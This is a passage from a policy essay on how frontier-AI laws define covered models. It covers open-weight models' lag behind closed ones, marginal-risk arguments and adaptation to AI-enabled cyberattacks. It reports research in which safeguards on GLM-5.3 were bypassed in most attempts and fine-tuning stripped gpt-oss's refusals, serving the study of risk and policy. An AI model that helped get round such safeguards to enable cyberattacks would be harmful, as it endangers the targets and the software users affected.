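| EU AI Act | Systemic risk presumed | Systemic risk presumed, but the provider can contest it | No presumption; the Commission could designate it |
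| SB 53 | Frontier model, with the full duties | Not covered | Not covered |

SB 53 covers only one of the three models that can build the tools, the one whose developer can still refuse requests and cut off users. The EU AI Act also covers the open-weight model, mainly because the Act's training-compute threshold is a tenth of SB 53's. Neither law automatically covers the distilled model.

In California, whether a small model counts as frontier could also depend on how the developer makes it. If the leading company removed nine-tenths of its own model's parameters and then trained it a little more, the total would arguably include the original run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, because the law counts the computing used to modify a model together with the computing used to train the original. A distilled model with the same abilities starts with new weights, so only its own training would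 normally count.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a smaller variant of a general-purpose AI model also counts as a general-purpose model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The variant is therefore subject to the AI Act's basic duties, but it does not necessarily pose a systemic risk.

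Suppose two years pass and dozens of better models appear, but nobody amends either law. The last two rows of the table stay the same. The former leader has dropped out of the one-year band, but it is still a frontier model in California and still presumed to pose a systemic risk in Europe, and the distilled model is still outside both laws although it can build the same tools.

### Contesting the European presumption

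The developer of the open-weight model might try to avoid the systemic-risk duties by pointing out that its model is worse than the best models. Article 52 of the Act allows it to submit arguments with its notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risks because of its "specific characteristics".

Its best argument rests on the Act's definitions. High-impact capabilities must match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and tests show that this model is six months behind them in everything. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without them cannot pose a systemic risk under the Act, even if it can build complete cyberattack tools.

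Commentators describe the test differently. Maldonado writes that a developer can rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the developer must show, with evidence of the model's capabilities, that it does not pose a systemic risk. Under that test, the Commission could consider what the model can do as well as how it ranks against others.

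The Commission would have good grounds to reject the argument. Every model eventually falls behind, so trailing the leaders is hardly an exceptional characteristic. If it were enough, most developers above 10<sup>25</sup> operations could rebut the presumption, and the presumption would achieve very little. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, also says that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks, citing their reach, scalability and scaffolding (the software that people build around a model). However, this is guidance, and a court could prefer the literal definitions.

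Even if the developer won, the European Commission could designate the model under the other part of Article 51. *Annex XIII* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The model would still need capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. An open-weight model that thousands of companies run for free might well have an equivalent impact. The case is harder to make for a model with few users, even though a handful of criminals could cause severe harm with it.

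If the Commission resisted, a developer therefore probably could not escape the category just because its model trailed the leaders. But the dangerous model would stay in the category because officials chose to keep it there, against the most literal reading of the definition. The further a new model trails the leaders, the stronger its developer's argument becomes, even if its dangerous capability is the same. Since the arguments accompany the notification, a developer can use them more easily if its model is behind from the start than if it led at notification and fell behind later.

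### Maldonado's case for a definition that moves

Maldonado considers the EU's definition a better starting point than a fixed number and wants Congress to go further. In the August 2026 article, Maldonado argues that if each legislature updates its own definition, the definitions will diverge and complicate compliance. Maldonado instead wants Congress to direct CAISI, in consultation with industry, to write a "dynamic definition based on capabilities" relevant to the risks that frontier laws address, and to update it regularly.

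Whether a definition based on dangerous capability can also be dynamic depends on what CAISI would update. Suppose the law covers any model that can build complete cyberattack tools on its own. CAISI could replace a test once developers had learned to train for it, or lower the compute threshold for testing. It could also add a new danger, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers. None of these changes would exempt a model that can build the tools, so the definition would remain fixed in that sense while the methods for applying it kept up with the technology.

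CAISI could also raise the capability threshold if better defences had made such tools less dangerous, which fits what Anderljung and colleagues meant by a dynamic category.

The conflict arises if CAISI raises the threshold only because too many models have reached it. CAISI would then exempt models as dangerous as those it already regulated.

Maldonado wants the category to stay focused on the "relatively small number of models whose capabilities warrant exceptional regulation". If many models come to have such capabilities, a statute would have to make clear whether capability or keeping the category small takes priority. Maldonado's criticism of compute thresholds suggests that capability should. Maldonado warns that a definition that is too narrow leaves risky systems outside the rules written for them, and exempting dangerous models to keep the category small would have the same effect.

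A workable statute could borrow the structure of the 2023 executive order by putting the dangerous capabilities in the main definition and an agency in charge of the technical conditions. Unlike the July text of the FRONTIER Act, it would have to let the agency lower a compute threshold as well as raise it.

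## How quickly open-weight models reach yesterday's frontier

The sooner other developers can repeat what the leaders have done, the more often an agency would have to lower a compute threshold. In 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the leaders by two to eight months, depending on the test. But most people could not run those models on their own computers.

### Why the leaders usually come first

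*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses a simple model to explain the order in which developers reach a capability. A developer spends i dollars on training. The chips available at the time determine how many operations that money buys, b = f<sub>h</sub>(i), and the algorithms available determine how much performance those operations produce, p = f<sub>a</sub>(b), so p = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(i)). Performance is something directly measurable, such as how well a model predicts text. Chips and algorithms both improve, so the same spending buys more performance over time.

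The cost of reaching a given level of performance therefore falls, and more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They also describe a performance effect, in which a developer that keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. This effect lets the largest investors move on to new capabilities while others are still reaching the old ones.

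The main example compares a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level. At first nobody can train a model that good. As efficiency improves, the large investor can train one, then the company, and finally the individual. By then the large investor's newest models are far beyond X.

Suppose capability X costs $1 billion when the large investor first reaches it, and the cost falls tenfold a year. A company with $100 million can train a model with X after one year, and a research group with $1 million can after three. By then, $1 billion buys what would have cost $1 trillion at the start. The lag depends on the ratio between the budgets and on how fast costs fall.

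In practice, leading companies also raise their budgets. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. If the next capability costs $3 billion to develop, the company with $100 million has to wait about a year and a half for it instead of a year. Leaders also increasingly keep their best algorithms secret, which makes the wait longer.

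The lag also shrinks where extra performance stops being useful, because the leaders gain little from their larger budgets and everyone else catches up. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so there is hardly any room left to lead on that task. Publishing a model's weights shortens the lag much faster. The example assumes that each developer has to train its own model, but once a company publishes a model with X, nobody else has to pay for the training. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost too.

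Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest investors will usually be the first to build models with a dangerous capability, and that more and more developers will then be able to build them too. They make an exception for some narrow models. AlphaFold took about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year, so a small laboratory could be first to build a dangerous biological model.

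Budgets and general efficiency gains don't fully explain how close the followers are. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, scored 148.2 after about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training. xAI's Grok 4, released less than seven months earlier, scored 147.4 after an estimated 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about 86 times as much. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, it improves less than fourfold in seven months. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but it would have to be more than 20 times too high for efficiency gains alone to explain the difference. xAI may have used compute unusually inefficiently, or Moonshot may have saved some compute through distillation.

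### How far behind the open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking the best open-weight model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. In the second, models had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's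 Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also did not tune its setup to the open-weight models, so they may be slightly better than their scores indicate.

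Barry's October 2026 figure of six to seven months comes from a cybersecurity version of the Epoch index. By then, the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 was five months behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but that lag refers only to the ability to build complete attack tools, which two models can share without having equal scores.

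Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier in general ability by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The lag seems to have shrunk in cybersecurity but grown slightly overall, so these trends are a poor basis for predicting how it will change.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated in a September 2026 report that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used data from the research organisation METR, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete half of the time, measured by how long they take a human. The report also estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If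 both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up completely in about a year. Such short trends seldom last, and Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, has described the report as partly advocacy.

The shortest recent figure for the lag, dated 3 December 2026, comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which used a general index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 points, a level that the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

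### Why the figures differ

GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, and testers' estimates of how far it lags behind the frontier range from about three to seven months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared it with earlier models both overall and in cybersecurity. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an Artificial Analysis index.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
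|---|---|---|
| General index, yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Cybersecurity, CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | About 4 months |
| Overall ability, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Simulated network attack, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

Part of the difference is real, because a model can be closer to the leaders in one field than in another. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's overall figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. On AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, the same model was only five months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

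The measured gap also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Developers can train for public tests, and open-weight developers seem to do so more. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but on CAISI's own private software test, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Private tests can also overstate the gap, because researchers often keep their questions secret by running open-weight models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run them badly. CAISI avoided this problem by downloading the weights and running the model on servers it rented.

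Researchers also disagree about what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculated its index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and treated an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required a higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six. The six-month figure fits the rest of Epoch AI's data better. Open-weight models were eight points behind on average, and Epoch AI finds that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points is about seven months of progress.

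The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because no better open-weight model had come out in the intervening 29 days. A figure taken on release day is therefore close to the minimum, while Epoch AI's average includes the time between releases. All these figures also exclude models that the leading companies have not released, so the lag behind the best existing model is longer.

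Even the amount of computing power a model uses during a test can change the result. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a Lyptus Research study that put open-weight models 5.7 months behind on 291 cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a human 3.1 hours when allowed two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when allowed ten million.

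A short lag can mean a large difference in ability if the leading models are improving quickly. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that Kimi K3, Moonshot's July 2026 model, was about six months behind, a shorter lag than its predecessors had, but added that "the months are denser now". Raschka's index put it 95 days behind at release. Yet when UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

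For a fixed definition, the relevant lag is the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach the capability threshold. General indexes indicate this lag only roughly, and measuring it requires a precise threshold. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step network attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. Kimi K3 therefore had the capability in July 2026 if the threshold is a single success, but not if it is success in half of the attempts.

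### Downloading a model and running it

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people can run it. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), and Tom's Hardware reports that the weights take up about 1.56 terabytes even when compressed. Mozilla's report describes models like K3 as open but not runnable by most people who have them, and the setup in the report uses 64 or more specialised AI chips. The developers of vLLM, a program for running models, recommend at least eight of Nvidia's large GB300 chips, and several groups of machines for heavy use.

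Smaller open-weight models are much weaker. In Mozilla's data, the best one that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for models that can run on one Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card that cost less than $2,500, to match the leading models. The lag was about six months on the Artificial Analysis index, seven on a set of difficult science questions, and twelve on a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be longer.

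The card has 32 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for about 40 billion parameters plus the text the model is working on. Kimi K3 has 70 times as many parameters. Home users therefore have to wait until somebody trains a much smaller model that is just as good. Long chains of reasoning also take up memory, so if a model writes 20,000 tokens before answering, the card has room for only about 25 billion parameters by Epoch AI's assumptions.

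At a 2026 conference, Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as good as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 in late 2027, roughly 18 months later (AI Engineer, 2026). GLM-5.2 was three to seven months behind the leading models, so models running on home computers would be nearly two years behind them. Osman called the forecast conservative.

People without such hardware can pay a hosting company to run the model, in which case the company can watch for misuse, or they can rent chips and load the weights themselves, as CAISI did. Renting chips takes more effort, but it lets the user remove the safeguards. For someone with a few thousand dollars, the price of running a large model may therefore matter more than the size of the weights.

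### How fast the price falls

AISI compared costs at the developers' advertised prices. A 100-million-token attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

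These per-task comparisons are more informative than per-token prices, because a model with a low price per token may need many more tokens to do the same work. For example, Kimi K3's published scores come from runs at maximum effort, which thezvi says typically use far more tokens than similar tests of its closed rivals.

*The Price of Progress (2025)* estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year because of competition, better chips and better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that prices fell more than tenfold over the two years to March 2025, though the drop varied widely between tasks. Mozilla puts the fall at up to 50-fold in three years, or less than fourfold a year. At the five- to tenfold rate, an attack attempt that costs $85 today would cost about $3 to $8 in 18 months.

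### A dangerous capability over 18 months

Suppose the leaders gain one point a month on some index, which is close to their recent pace on Epoch AI's index. In month 0, a company releases a closed model that scores 50, and tests show that models with this score can build complete cyberattack tools. In month 6, another developer publishes an open-weight model that also scores 50. In month 18, a third developer publishes an open-weight model that scores 50 and runs on a single computer. This 18-month lag is longer than Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for gaming computers and a little shorter than Osman's forecast.

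The table shows which of the three models count as frontier under a strict moving rule (no band below the best model), a moving rule with a 12-month band, and a fixed rule with a threshold of 50.

| Month | Best score | Models released with a score of 50 | Strict moving rule | 12-month moving rule | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| 1 | 51 | Closed | None | Closed | Closed |
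| 6 | 56 | Closed, open-weight | None | Closed, open-weight | Closed, open-weight |
| 12 | 62 | Closed, open-weight | None | Closed, open-weight | Closed, open-weight |
| 13 | 63 | Closed, open-weight | None | None | Closed, open-weight |
| 18 | 68 | Closed, open-weight, single-computer | None | None | Closed, open-weight, single-computer |

The strict rule drops the closed model as soon as the leaders improve on it, and never covers the other two. The 12-month rule covers the open-weight model from its release until month 12. After that, its developer has no frontier duties, although people can still download the weights and use them to build the same tools. The single-computer model is outside both moving rules from its release, even though it is the easiest of the three to run privately.

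If progress is steady, a 12-month rule covers a new model for 12 months minus its lag behind the leaders at release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, so the rule would cover it for about ten months. The rule never covers a model released more than a year behind, however dangerous it is.

A regulator could widen the band to 24 months. In the example, this would bring in the single-computer model, but only for six months. It would also bring in models that are not dangerous. In month 18, the wider band would cover every model that scores at least 44, including those between 44 and 49 that cannot build the tools.

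The result also depends on which abilities the regulator compares. DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind overall by CAISI's measure and five months behind on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks. Under a 12-month rule, it would count as a frontier model for four months after release if the regulator ranked models by overall ability, and for seven months if the regulator used the cybersecurity tasks.

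## Whether a dangerous capability still warrants regulation once it is widely available

Suppose people can use a model that runs on a single computer to build the same attack tools as they could with a closed model released 18 months earlier. Under a 12-month rule, the newer model never counts as frontier. Whether this is a mistake depends on why a government regulated the closed model. It may have done so because nobody knew what the newest models could do, because few people could get such tools, or because defenders needed time to prepare, and those reasons can expire. If the reason was that people can do serious damage with the tools, it still applies 18 months later.

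### Known and unknown abilities

According to the argument from uncertainty, governments should single out the newest models because nobody yet knows what they can do. People learn a model's abilities by testing and using it, so after a year or two it no longer needs special treatment. The Toxic Substances Control Act treats new chemicals similarly.

Recent tests support the premise about new models. AISI built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A regulator who knew everything about the earlier model would still have needed to test the later ones.

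People may not fully know what older models can do. A new harness, the software that gives a model tools and memory, can bring out abilities that earlier tests missed. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of attacker groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Eric Loui, a CrowdStrike analyst, said that older open-weight models work well enough for many of these groups. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker only named the target and asked for a way in. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

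Even complete knowledge of a model would justify lifting only some duties. If tests establish that a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it remains dangerous even though its capability is no longer uncertain. A duty to investigate the model can reasonably end when the investigation does, but the model's age does not affect the reason for keeping safeguards against a danger the investigation found. American chemicals law makes the same distinction, since the Environmental Protection Agency can restrict a substance that has been on its list for decades if it finds an unreasonable risk.

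### What one more release adds

Developers often defend a release by pointing to its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and tools. Suppose anyone can download a model that builds attack tools. If a second model refuses to help an attacker, the attacker will use the first, so blocking the second prevents little harm and deprives everyone who wanted it for something useful.

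This argument has two factual premises. Attackers must be able to get the capability elsewhere, and the alternative must serve them about as well.

There is good evidence that people who want AI help with cyberattacks can get it from open-weight models. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported on tests of GLM-5.2 by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. The model refused none of the offensive cybersecurity tasks, and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. In CAISI's tests, its safeguards also allowed help with building cyberattacks. They blocked some sensitive biology questions, but fewer than the safeguards of American models did. These safeguards matter little to a determined user, who can remove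 them.

Fasano and colleagues bypassed the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the technique. The same simple techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in the comparison, but CAISI's results for the earlier model are consistent with these findings.

The premise that the alternative serves attackers equally well is weaker. In September 2026, *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, observed that most documented criminal use of AI had so far involved closed models, although good open-weight ones were already available. If open-weight models were just as useful to criminals, more of them would probably have switched. However, criminal use of closed models is easier to document, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can see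 what their customers do and publish reports about it, whereas nobody can watch a person who runs an open-weight model at home.

In November, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) linked a rise in attacks to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The resellers sell illicit access to models that run on a company's servers. Some attackers evidently still pay for this access when they could download a model for free, so safeguards on closed models probably still prevent some harm.

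### The choice of baseline

Marginal risk also depends on what a regulator compares a model with. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1%, and ten companies release models one after another, each adding half a percentage point. A regulator that compares each model with those already released, and approves any that adds less than one point, will approve all ten, and the yearly chance will rise to 6%.

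| Release | Yearly chance afterwards | Added since the previous release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Second | 2% | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| Third | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Tenth | 6% | 0.5 points | 5 points |

If the regulator instead measures every release against the original 1%, and allows a total increase of one percentage point, it approves two models and stops the third. A rule that limited each release's increase relative to the current risk would be worse. The first release raises the chance of an attack by half and the tenth by only an eleventh, so models would pass more easily as the risk grew.

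The third company can fairly complain that its model adds no more risk than the first company's did. Fishing crews that arrive after others have used up a quota can make the same complaint, but governments still set quotas because the survival of the fish depends on the total catch.

A better objection to a fixed baseline is that later releases may add no risk. If nine of the ten models duplicate the first, the yearly chance stays at 1.5%, and a fixed baseline could eventually lead the regulator to stop a harmless release. To choose the right baseline, the regulator would need to know whether each release adds risk or duplicates an earlier one. But half a percentage point is much smaller than the error in any present estimate of such a risk, so ten separate studies could each find no measurable increase even if the releases together added five points.

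The baseline also has to account for planned releases. Suppose three companies plan to publish equally dangerous models in the same month. Each can say that its own model makes no difference because the other two will publish anyway. All three may be right, yet if all three held back, attackers would not get the capability. A company decides only about its own model, so it can reasonably consider marginal risk. A regulator decides for every company it can reach, so it should compare the outcome if its rule binds all of them with the outcome if it binds none. If one of the three is in a country that will not cooperate, restricting the other two may achieve much less.

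### OpenAI's two tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI used both a fixed threshold and a comparison with existing models before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could train the larger model to reach OpenAI's High capability threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It separately asked whether publishing the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models.

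In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make an open-weight model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with expert knowledge and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. Extra training reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero and left its other abilities intact. The researchers then trained one version on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

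Neither version reached OpenAI's High level. The researchers mainly compared them with OpenAI's o3, which the company had already rated below High. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the rest. Neither the hacking version nor o3 completed any attacks in the simulated networks without hints.

The comparison with other open-weight models was less clear. On most biology tests, at least one of them scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss, though the version with special biology training generally scored higher. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, that version beat DeepSeek's R1 with a browser by about three to five points. Wallace and colleagues had not given the rival models the same training, so its lead probably overstates what gpt-oss added. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological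 capability.

The model stayed below the fixed threshold and added little to what was already available, so OpenAI did not have to choose between the tests. The choice is harder when a model exceeds the threshold but is no better than one people can already download. A company that relied only on the comparison could release such a model. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on the comparison alone, because a series of open-weight releases could reach High or even Critical without any single large step. They also acknowledge that test scores leave out differences such as how easily people can run or retrain a model. An equally capable model that runs on cheaper hardware could therefore add risk that their comparison does not measure.

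The study also bears on the argument from uncertainty. The researchers tried additional methods on hacking tasks, such as letting the model choose among several next steps, and none improved its results by more than four percentage points. In 2025, then, OpenAI had a fairly good idea of what the model could do with the tools of the time, but could not test it with harnesses that nobody had written yet.

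### Clauses about competitors

Some developers have built marginal risk into their safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to reduce its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026.

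A company with a clause that lets it weaken its safeguards when a rival's are weaker still uses a fixed capability threshold, but what it has to do above that threshold depends on its rivals. Suppose its safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 20%. If the company believes attackers would use the rival's model instead, the clause lets it weaken its own safeguards until they stop, say, 25%. If other companies with the same clause did likewise, the least careful developer would largely determine how well they all protected their models.

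The duty to stay ahead of the competitor does little to prevent this, because the clause does not specify how far ahead the company must stay. The condition about overall risk is more useful, but only if the company chooses a sensible baseline. If it takes the rival's release as given, it will usually find that weaker safeguards add little risk. The situation the clause describes is no longer hypothetical, because a rival has released GLM-5.3, a model with strong attack capabilities and weak safeguards.

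Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause, along with a promise to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The 2026 policy extends the same reasoning by separating the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

There is a reasonable case for these clauses, because a company that keeps expensive safeguards after everyone else has dropped them may lose customers without making anyone safer. But this assumes that attackers can easily use another model, and the trade in illicit access to closed models suggests that many still prefer closed ones. The assumption is riskier in biology, where a person without scientific training may need the most reliable model available and one success could be catastrophic.

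### Time to prepare

Helen Toner, who ran the 2023 workshops with Fist, made the best-known case for adaptation two years later in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the largest and most expensive systems of the day, from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. A fixed capability gets cheaper over time, so anyone trying to restrict it has to watch more people and more computers every year.

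She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear bomb kept falling. Inspectors could control it at first, but eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that real nuclear controls required a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb depends on enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck once people can download a capable model.

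Toner therefore wants governments to use the lag between the leading models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", when defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She would lengthen the buffer by having developers delay the open release of new capabilities for a limited time, and by improving tests so that they reveal dangerous capabilities earlier.

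*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given capability. The definition holds constant what the models can do and how many people have them, so any reduction in harm must come from changes elsewhere in society. It fits closely with the "dynamic category" of Anderljung, one of the paper's co-authors, because a dangerous capability can stop warranting special rules once society can cope with it.

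Adaptation justifies lifting a rule only if the lag before a capability becomes widely available is long enough, defenders use that time, and their defences work. Toner argues against trying to restrict a capability indefinitely, but warns that the time may be too short, or the changes too difficult, to prevent enormous damage. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

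### Defences against cyberattack

Adaptation is most likely to succeed in software, because a company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to millions of computers. Anthropic limited its release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give defenders time to prepare before comparable models became widely available. According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders with access found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before a comparable open-weight model appeared. Z.ai then gave defenders a little more time by holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the model's controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported.

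Defenders did use some of this time. By September, software makers had been releasing patches at record rates for months, and no comparable rise in attacks had appeared, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. But in NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, three officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using programs that security professionals had written for authorised tests. One of these programs was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

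The rise began soon after GLM-5.3 became available, but the timing does not establish that GLM-5.3 caused it. CrowdStrike's evidence concerns older models, and the test programs also made attacks easier.

The officials found that the weaknesses attackers exploited were not new, and wrote that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. But the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. This is a problem for the marginal-risk argument, because a regulator that looked only for new capabilities would have concluded that the tools added nothing, even though they contributed to more attacks.

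More encouragingly, the officials believe that good security practice can prevent "nearly everything" they have seen. Attacks of this kind also produce a lot of suspicious activity that defenders can detect, although future tools may produce less of it. This supports the premise that the defences work, at least against attackers' methods in autumn 2026.

Even when defences are available, organisations may not have put them in place. Suppose 20 serious flaws affect a company in a year, and it has a 95% chance of repairing each one in time. If the repairs are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 64% (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). With 99% reliability, the chance is still 18%. Human attackers might never have found the flaw it missed, but an AI agent can check them all with little effort. Associated Press' *British Spy Chief Warns of AI's 'Catastrophic Risks' and Cyber Disruption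 Ahead* (2026) reports that a late-November attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions left some services offline for at least a week, and that the prime minister called it "AI-enabled". The attack may have involved either kind of model.

Repairs can also help attackers for a while, because software makers often publish the code for a repair before it reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that, in offline experiments, GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such repairs to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The attacks let a web page read files on a visitor's computer. The researchers could not do the same with Chrome, though *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) adds that a stronger model or better instructions might succeed.

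According to iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), the researchers notified Mozilla of a flaw that the attacks relied on, and Mozilla fixed it with Firefox 159 on 27 October. Software makers can also shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. But neither measure removes the danger for people who are slow to update, or whose routers and phones no longer receive updates.

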